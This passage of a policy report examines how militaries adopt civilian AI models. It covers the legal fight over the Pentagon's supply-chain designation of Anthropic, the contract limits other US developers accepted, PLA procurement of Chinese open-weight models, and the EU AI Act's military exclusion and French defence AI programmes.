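Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the posts announcing the ban, and Michael's memo listed its statements to the press as a reason for the higher risk rating. The D.C. Circuit agreed that advocacy about AI safety is protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. These findings can be partly reconciled, because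 Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond ending a contract. But the same person issued both designations in the same week, supported by much the same memo.

In the California case, the government told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the ban simply by signing on 27 February. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms cannot have been the only reason for the designation, although it may still have made officials suspicious.

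The courts also disagreed about whether the government had to let Anthropic respond before acting. Lin held that it did, since nothing in the record showed that the government couldn't wait. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, received a response, and refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority concluded that Anthropic could no longer show that the late hearing had harmed it.

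Neither case is finished. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the appeal, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The legal writer Frazier (2026) criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own explanations of the law point to different threats.

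The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and the full court could still reach the same result after a rehearing.

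In California, the government appealed Lin's earlier order suspending the ban to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin gave her final judgment in August. Her judgment helps Anthropic with civilian agencies and with contractors' other business, but it can't restore the company's place in Pentagon systems while the section 4713 designation stands. Even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

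### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement permits use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The first two appear almost identical to Anthropic's limits.

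The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than its list of red lines. It forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. For intelligence work, it cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and existing surveillance statutes, and it prohibits unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. After public criticism, OpenAI said in early March that the two sides had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

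Less is public about Google and xAI. According to press reports, Google's agreement for classified work states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions. These terms would record a shared expectation but leave Google little power to enforce it. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work with no publicly known exceptions. Hegseth may have had such companies in mind when he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

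### Does a limit that repeats the law add anything?

Suppose an analyst asks a model to list everyone who attended protests in a city by combining public social media posts with phone-location records the government bought from a data broker. Pentagon lawyers might conclude that no warrant is needed because the records were for sale. A contract for all lawful uses would then allow the request. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would forbid it regardless of what the lawyers concluded. OpenAI's March wording also appears to forbid it because it names purchased data, but that wording is more open to dispute when a search aimed at foreigners unintentionally includes many Americans.

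The difference is greater for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of certain systems, but it does not prohibit them. A promise to keep human control wherever policy requires it therefore adds no restrictions beyond the Pentagon's own. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models in autonomous weapons entirely until models became more reliable.

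A clause that repeats the law can still be useful in two ways. First, if an agency ignores an internal directive that is part of the contract, the supplier can claim a breach or end the agreement. Without such a clause, a company usually can't sue over the violation. Second, the clause can preserve today's rules. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it was signed, so relaxing them later would not widen what the Pentagon may do with its models. That could matter if the Pentagon loosens its weapons directive in the planned update. No court has tested OpenAI's interpretation.

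Both benefits depend on the supplier learning of a violation and being willing to act on it. If OpenAI concluded during a war that the Pentagon had broken the agreement and moved to end its service, officials could, on the D.C. Circuit's reading, describe the withdrawal as a risk that the company would deny them the product. Good intentions would be no defence. Trump's June memorandum against suppliers disabling military models adds to the pressure not to withdraw, so OpenAI's right to leave is probably worth less than it was in February.

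In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei reportedly called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the public messaging about the deal "straight up lies". His judgment needs some discounting because OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost. The published wording shows that OpenAI did obtain restrictions, but those on weapons mostly follow rules the Pentagon writes for itself.

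### The case for leaving the decision to government

The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose that Anthropic barred, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objects to a private company setting the limit. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funds, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. On this view, a company that disagrees with government policy should argue its case in public like anyone else, rather than attach conditions to the tools that soldiers use.

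Democratic control is a strong reason to reject a supplier's veto over particular operations, but a weaker reason to reject a condition both sides agree to in advance. Governments buy many commercial products on terms they did not write, and an elected official signs or declines each contract. If Congress thinks AI suppliers should not be able to set such conditions, it can ban them by law, which would have more democratic authority than a post by a cabinet secretary.

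Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument against such limits in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, and he filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". For example, the crew of a ship under attack from dozens of drones and missiles may have only a few seconds to respond. If the ship's defence system uses a model whose contract bars lethal autonomous warfare, the crew may not know whether the bar applies to shooting down a missile with nobody on board, or whether it matters that some of the aircraft have pilots. The captain has no time to find out, and a planner who isn't sure may avoid the model altogether.

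Law is often vague too, but commanders cope with the help of military lawyers who, unlike Anthropic's lawyers, know the operation, can see classified information and answer to the same chain of command. Careful drafting could remove some of the doubt, for example by exempting defences against incoming weapons, and the two sides were exchanging drafts until the day Anthropic received its notice. But nobody can list every future case, and whoever decides the remaining ones holds real power over operations.

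None of this shows that the government needed to ban Anthropic. A Lawfare commentary on the California case listed the ordinary measures: ending the contract, declining to renew it, telling main contractors not to use Anthropic on particular projects or, in an extreme case, bringing formal debarment proceedings. The Pentagon argued in court that its ordinary powers did not deal well enough with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael had not raised this problem in his memo and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon because tracing every contractor's use of Claude would have caused delay and expense.

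### The case for letting suppliers set limits

A developer has usually tested its model more than anyone else and knows more about where it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing military expertise. This is a good argument for a limit on autonomous weapons. An engineer would be unwise to ignore a manufacturer's warning that a component fails above a certain temperature just because the manufacturer has never flown in combat.

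But Anthropic does not run the Pentagon's tests or see how soldiers use the model, so its knowledge has gaps. A limit based on reliability should also expire once the model becomes reliable, so the contract would need to specify what evidence would lift the limit and who would judge that evidence. Expertise is a weaker argument for the surveillance limit, because a model could reliably compile accurate files on millions of people and still be doing what Anthropic objected to.

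The argument for the surveillance limit is mainly that law changes more slowly than technology. For decades, scattered records were so laborious to read and connect that people had some privacy even where no statute protected it. A model that can read millions of records removes much of that protection before Congress has voted. Supporters of supplier limits see them as a stopgap until Congress legislates. But such a limit reflects one company's values, which may change with its owners or finances and which other suppliers may not share.

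The Tech Justice Law Project and other groups that filed a brief in the case argued that a ban on full autonomy, such as Anthropic's, does not go far enough to meet international law. A system in which a person approves each strike after looking at it for a few seconds would respect Anthropic's limit as long as the person made the decision, but it might still fail to protect civilians.

The punishment also affected other companies. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that a permanent ban would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by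 billions of dollars. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies said that the ban would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers openly.

This evidence comes from Anthropic and its supporters, and the California court's order of 26 March suspended much of the ban before its full effects could appear. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Eight companies signed agreements for "lawful operational use" in May. They may have signed because the ban frightened them, or they may never have wanted limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief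 supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so some people at those companies disagreed with the Pentagon's approach.

### Making models replaceable

One proposal is to build military systems so that the Pentagon can replace any model quickly. The Pentagon could keep at least two approved models behind the same interface, and hold the prompts, test cases and training examples itself so that it doesn't lose them when it changes supplier. A company could then refuse a use without endangering an operation, and the Pentagon could drop the company without calling it a security threat. Hegseth's preference for modular systems and Trump's order to use several suppliers are already in line with this proposal.

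In 2026 the Pentagon was not yet able to switch models quickly, since officials expected that removing Claude from classified work would take about seven months. A replacement must also perform as well as the old model, and staff need time to learn the errors it tends to make, so a second model that nobody has used in practice would be of limited help in an emergency.

If the Pentagon could replace one model with another, the legal case for a designation would also be weaker. Sections 3252 and 4713 both require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and switching to a model that is already approved and running would be an obvious less intrusive measure. The Pentagon would still have to deal with contractors who had built the unwanted model into their own products.

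The proposal offers much less to people who support supplier limits because they fear mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Anthropic refuses a task and the Pentagon can quickly give it to Grok, the refusal keeps Anthropic's model out of the work but doesn't prevent it. A supplier can restrain the military only while its model is hard to replace or its competitors insist on the same terms. A limit that binds the Pentagon whichever model it uses would have to come from Congress.

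## How do civilian models reach China's military?

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a unit of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can adopt one without dealing with its developer. Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because only Anthropic could deliver what the Pentagon wanted, but the PLA seldom depends on a developer in this way. If the Chinese authorities did need a developer's help, the law would give them ways to press for it. PLA units often publish their requests, so it is much easier to establish which models they want than how often the authorities press developers for help.

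### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's state policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces. It grew out of an older policy that mainly used the arms industry to support the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the factories more efficient, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) recount in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Xi wants civilian companies and universities to supply the military, partly for their technology and partly to give state arms makers some competition.

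In 2017 Xi set up a Communist Party body to run the policy, the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, and became its chair. The commission coordinates ministries, provinces and the military, while PLA units and procurement departments do the buying under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A separate government agency licenses companies to develop and make weapons. Civilian technology firms also get subsidies and tax incentives for adapting their products to military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises an article by CSET researchers.

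Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear and see no change in the underlying goals. One plausible reason is that Washington began citing the phrase when sanctioning Chinese companies.

### What the law can require of a company

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. An intelligence agency could plausibly use the law to ask a developer for user records, an engineer's time or an unreleased model. People can report abuses by intelligence officers under the law, but it sets out no procedure for contesting a request in court. The law covers only intelligence work, so a PLA hospital that wants a chatbot cannot use it to demand one and still has to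 buy it.

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows more but applies only in an emergency. Once the state has ordered a mobilisation, the authorities can requisition civilian resources if their own reserves fall short, and the owners must comply but are compensated. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials. That definition clearly covers a data centre full of AI chips and less clearly covers a file of model weights, though few companies would contest a requisition during a war.

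Neither law makes a developer part of the PLA in peacetime. The laws mainly prevent Chinese developers from credibly promising foreign customers that they would refuse the state. The United States has compulsory powers too, as Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act showed. But Anthropic refused in public, sued, and won one of its two cases, and a Chinese developer would have little prospect of doing the same.

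### From notice to award

An open PLA purchase usually starts on a military procurement website. If a project is large or unfamiliar, the unit may publish a draft of its requirements and ask for comments. It then issues a request for proposals with the technical details, which can include the model's name, the type of chip and whether the system must work offline. Companies submit bids, and the unit publishes an award notice that names the winner, lists up to three of the most competitive bids and often gives the price. Installation, testing and daily use follow and leave almost no public trace.

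For secret work, the unit can invite selected companies or go straight to one, and the supplier needs a security qualification. McFaul and colleagues note that companies have good reason to compete even for small public contracts, because doing one well can lead to invitation-only work with higher margins. The public notices therefore probably give a better picture of the PLA's routine and experimental purchases than of its most sensitive ones.

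### What PLA units have asked for

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, drawing on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The report was mainly about American companies that use the models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but it also covered PLA purchasing records, which are detailed in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026). In April, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) had described similar purchase requests. In the table, the 2025 requests come from McFaul and Bresnick and the rest from the House report.

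| Date | What a PLA buyer wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, adaptable on site | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range for a unit in Anhui Province | DeepSeek "and other large models" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
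| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on an internal network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

Much of this is office work, and a civilian hospital or ministry might have written some of the requests. The cyber ranges are more clearly military. A cyber range is a closed network on which people practise breaking into computers and defending them, and the July buyer wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui unit had used the same two phrases sixteen months earlier, so the July notice is better evidence of continuing interest than of a new ambition. The later buyer may have copied an old notice,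 or the first project may have fallen short and led to another attempt. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The May 2026 request covers four model families, and a buyer whose system can run all four does not depend on any one developer. The Pentagon has been seeking the same independence since its break with Anthropic. Open weights make this easier for the PLA because it can try another model without a new supplier agreement.

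The House report's most direct allegation about a developer concerns Zhipu, a Beijing company on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. According to IANS, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

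In American intelligence writing, moderate confidence usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been negotiating a purchase, asking for help with a model they had already downloaded, or sharing targets, and each would imply a very different relationship. The House Homeland Security Committee lists a classified annex in the report's contents, so the full case may be stronger than the public one.

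### What a notice proves

A purchase notice is good evidence that a PLA unit wanted something specific on a given date and had written down its requirements. If the notice names DeepSeek, the unit probably also believed it was allowed to use DeepSeek. An award notice also lists the seller and perhaps the price.

A procurement notice does not show that the contractor delivered, that the system worked, or that anyone used it after the demonstration. The January 2026 request, for example, was for servers that could support development work with two models. It might have led to a working command system or to servers that were barely used. A notice also does not show that the model's developer was involved. A contractor can download Qwen without telling Alibaba. Airbnb similarly runs customised Qwen models on its own infrastructure, and told the committees that it has no commercial agreement with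 a Chinese developer.

Counting notices is also a poor way to measure adoption. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The study's source platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. A search for a model's name will miss units that asked only for "a large model", as well as every secret purchase. The notices show that the PLA wants civilian models for a wide range of work, but not how much it now uses them for that work.

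### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues assembled the largest public collection of contract award notices, 2,857 of them from 2023 and 2024. They counted anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, so the collection includes drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language models. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, they looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

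| Type of seller | Sellers with at least two contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of these sellers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But they received about a quarter of the disclosed money, while state-owned companies received more than 60 per cent. The biggest state-owned winner, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. Among the companies reporting no state ownership, only iFlytek Digital won at least 20.

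Some of these firms are private only in a loose sense. iFlytek Digital, which sold the PLA a speech-processing and translation system, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives owned part of it afterwards. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former engineer at a state aircraft institute, took large investments from two regional governments. McFaul and colleagues say many of the companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

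The contracts that disclosed a value totaled $535.5 million over two years. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The comparison is rough, because the ceiling is a maximum rather than actual spending and the Chinese total excludes the PLA's secret contracts, but it suggests that the published purchases are mostly small projects. The purchases also predate the rush to adopt DeepSeek's models that followed the release of R1 in January 2025.

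Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts in that later period to build DeepSeek into PLA tools. One of the largest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers based mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips. Its military contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, were all for hardware. When the PLA adopts a free model, the company that profits may therefore be the one that supplies the computers to run it.

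### A directed system or an uneven market?

Some American officials see this as one centrally directed system. The chairmen of the two House committees write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They point to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that keep loss-making developers in business. Given this support, the intelligence law and a Party commission chaired by Xi, it seems reasonable to assume that the PLA can call on any Chinese AI company it likes.

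The procurement evidence looks more like a market, though an uneven one. The military would have little reason to advertise for a translation system if it could simply order Alibaba to build one. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts in the CSET collection. Companies without declared state ownership won 61 per cent of the time when they appeared among the listed bidders, against 63 per cent for state-owned companies. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign of real competition, although the notices leave out weaker bids and so overstate success rates for both groups.

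There are also signs that fusion works less well than intended. State-owned companies remain shielded from competition for major weapons, and the PLA's purchase of Tengden's TB-001 combat drone is one of its first known purchases of a complete weapon system from a company that is not state-owned. Secrecy is another barrier, because a small AI company may have to pay for a security qualification before it can read the requirements for sensitive work and find out whether it could sell anything. Shanxi 100 Trust has qualified, and Cheung and Lau say its eligibility for classified projects has helped it compete against state-owned firms. Meanwhile, a purge has removed more than a hundred senior officers, many in connection with corrupt procurement, and has disrupted the approval chains for defence purchases.

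The requests don't look centrally planned either. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed thousands of them from 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List* and found the PLA pursuing AI for every domain of warfare, with uses ranging from decision support to combining data from different sensors. Many requests had short development timelines, which The Decoder describes as a strategy of fast and fairly cheap experiments. This could be deliberate central policy, or it could equally be the result of many units hearing that Xi wants "intelligentized" warfare and each buying AI to show that they are responding.

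Yu's (2026) account of the civilian industry, *China's Approach to AI*, falls somewhere between the two readings. Yu quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls this arrangement managed pluralism. The state provides energy, data centres and a protected market for Chinese chips, and companies then compete. The PLA seems to benefit from this much as other Chinese customers do, and it doesn't have to direct DeepSeek's research to do so.

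The two readings are partly about different things, since one concerns what the state could do in a crisis and the other what it normally does. The growth in private suppliers doesn't settle the matter, because the boom in China's technology sector could also explain it. Two-thirds of the companies without declared state ownership in the CSET study were founded after 2010, during that boom, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the trend. The best-supported view is that the PLA usually buys as an ordinary customer, though its suppliers know it could one day compel them.

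The disagreement has few practical consequences for open-weight models, because the PLA can obtain the weights whichever reading is correct. It would matter much more if the best Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models. The PLA would then need a developer's cooperation for each new version, as the Pentagon does, and outsiders would learn whether the state gets that cooperation by asking, paying or ordering. Until then, evidence of direct contact, such as the visits to Zhipu, is more informative than another notice that names DeepSeek.

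### What Beijing and the companies say

Chinese officials have long said that military-civil fusion is normal practice, including in the United States. They have a point, since the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also relies on civilian AI companies and presses them to serve military needs. The stronger American complaint is that Chinese companies are less free to refuse. Beijing also denies that its AI industry owes its progress to others. After US agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of copying the abilities of American models, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the industry's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

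The companies have said little about specific PLA purchases. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions for its October 2025 report, and Huawei declined to comment. Zhipu said in January 2025 that its addition to the Entity List had no factual basis, and Alibaba denied in November 2025 helping the Chinese military against American targets. These statements do not rule out regular use of Zhipu's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen by PLA units.

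The December 2024 licence for DeepSeek's original V3 model prohibited military use "in any way". A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restriction, so a PLA contractor who adopts R1 isn't breaking DeepSeek's rules. DeepSeek may have chosen the MIT licence just to offer programmers around the world the simplest and most popular terms.

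### Which Chinese rules govern military use

China regulates civilian generative AI quite closely, but those rules largely don't cover military use. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A model on a closed PLA network is not a public service, so the measures' requirements on content, complaints and security assessment would not ordinarily apply to it. The Data Security Law likewise leaves the protection of military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would not restrict the PLA either, because they concern technology that leaves the country.

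The civilian rules can still influence military models indirectly. A developer may train a model to avoid politically forbidden answers so that it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. A PLA analyst who asks the same model to summarise foreign news about Taiwan might then get a summary that omits politically sensitive details. A contractor could try to remove this behaviour with further training if someone noticed it.

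The PLA has no known public equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. China has made broader commitments internationally. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations arms talks, it called on states to keep weapon systems under human control, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment specifies how long an officer must spend checking a target that a model recommends, or whether the officer needs to see the evidence for the recommendation.

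The PLA's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the military may no longer be able to keep this promise. The newspaper's position is a statement of doctrine, not an order that units must obey, but it tells officers what their superiors want to hear. That has some influence in an army where political loyalty affects promotion.

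PLA researchers are more candid about reliability. Cheung and Lau found that some military authors praised DeepSeek for running on less advanced Chinese chips, while others reported serious faults. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3, although V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced unstable tactical advice, such as over-aggressive target assignments. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the experts may have had smaller derivatives in mind. Defence institutes also complained of varying response times, results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests with too few samples to support firm conclusions.

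Some authors worried that a chain of automated reasoning nobody can inspect would weaken human oversight and make it harder to say who was responsible for a lethal mistake. Supporters of wide deployment responded by proposing federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. These measures could help show that nobody had tampered with a model and that only authorised staff were using it, but they would not stop an untampered model from giving an authorised officer a bad target.

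The academic papers show that people inside the system know about these problems, but not whether anyone with authority over purchases must act on them. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), but a published experiment may never be used outside the laboratory. Outsiders can often learn which model a PLA unit requested and sometimes what its contractor charged, but they have no comparable record of the tests the model had to pass, the mistakes it made or the times a commander overruled it.

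## How do European states adopt civilian models for defence?

The European Union's AI Act excludes military use, roughly as China's rules for public chatbots do, so each government decides which civilian models its forces may use and on what terms. France is building its own command software with mostly French suppliers. Germany has rejected the American integrator Palantir for one large project, while Britain and NATO have bought from it.

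### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes any AI system that someone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if it is an unmodified civilian product and whatever type of organisation is involved. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission gives the example of a private company that does surveillance for an intelligence agency.

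A defence ministry is not automatically exempt from the EU's AI Act. If it used a model to rank applicants for civilian clerical jobs, it might have to follow the Act's rules on recruitment, although it could argue that staffing is part of defence. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle such a dispute.

Under recital 24, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a civilian system falls outside the Act when an army uses it for military purposes, whether or not anyone has adapted it. But an organisation that uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, must first make sure the system complies with the Act. For example, a fire service that borrowed an army's image-analysis tool after a flood would have to do this during the emergency.

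The EU AI Act does not restrict the transfer of AI from civilian to military use, which is the usual direction for foundation models. Its checks on transfers from military to civilian use are not yet fully in force. The duties for its main list of high-risk uses, which includes policing and recruitment, start on 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide by the compliance company Modulos.

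### One Mistral model, two customers

A developer such as Mistral, in Paris, might sell a model to banks and also fine-tune a copy to summarise intelligence reports for an army. The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model, the trained network, and a system, the finished tool that people use. Article 2(1)(a) covers both, but the military exclusion mentions only systems.

Mistral therefore still has duties under the EU's AI Act for the model it sells to banks. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. The developer of such a model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free, open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they are powerful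 enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The army's summary tool falls outside the Act because its use is purely military. It is therefore exempt from the Act's requirements for human oversight, record-keeping and checks before use, and from its bans on certain practices.

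If the army fine-tunes the model itself, it would rarely take on a developer's duties, because the Commission applies those only to significant modifications and suggests a threshold of one-third of the original training computation. If Mistral fine-tunes the model and delivers the copy only to the army, it is less clear whether the AI Act's military exclusion applies, because the exclusion does not mention models. Regulators would probably not intervene, since the EU treaties make national security each state's own responsibility.

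| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Mistral sells the base model to companies | Yes, the duties on general-purpose models |
| A bank uses it to screen loan applicants | Yes, the high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| An army uses it to summarise intelligence | Not to the army's tool, but Mistral keeps its duties for the base model |
| A supplier sells one tool to both the army and the police | Yes, and the supplier must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
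| The police borrow a tool made only for the army | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies first |

The army benefits somewhat from the civilian rules, because Mistral has to document the base model anyway. But that documentation cannot describe how the model behaves after military fine-tuning. The army may also choose not to tell Mistral about failures on a classified network, since the EU treaties allow a state to withhold information when disclosure would harm its essential security interests. EU export controls and product liability law are separate from the AI Act and have their own limits.

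### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including Britain, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence, as does the organisation's founding statute of 1949. The convention is slightly stricter on national security. Governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security interests, but they must still act consistently with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

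The defence exclusion does not repeat those conditions. Armies still have obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights and the laws of war, but neither contains rules written for AI, such as one specifying what an army must record about a model's output.

### France: an agency, a developer and a command system

France has gone further than other European states towards a national supply of military AI. In March 2024 its defence ministry announced an AI agency, AMIAD, and said it would move €2 billion of its 2024–2030 budget to AI. Ruitenberg (2024, *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*) reported that the ministry would also let French defence companies run their AI on a secure supercomputer. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, called it "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material on a network that was not completely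 secure.

In January 2026 France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that sets general terms for later orders. The armed forces and several public research bodies can use it to obtain Mistral's models, software and services, and run them on French infrastructure. The full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral kept any limits on use like those Anthropic wanted. Le Fil IA's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026) lists the Mistral partnership among AMIAD's current projects, along with a robotic unit called Pendragon and the command system Arcadia.

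Arcadia, France's alternative to Palantir's Maven, combines battlefield data into one picture for commanders. In Ruitenberg (2026), *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, names Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus among the companies involved. The French army tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France before taking it to a NATO exercise in Poland. It has also developed its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier.

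France presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026 but does not expect it to enter service before the end of 2027 (Lausson, 2026, *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*). Suppliers are still competing for the work. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) reported that Thales had built a contender in five months and planned to bid for every layer of the system. If Thales won them all, the French military would avoid the risk of depending on Palantir but would risk depending on Thales instead.

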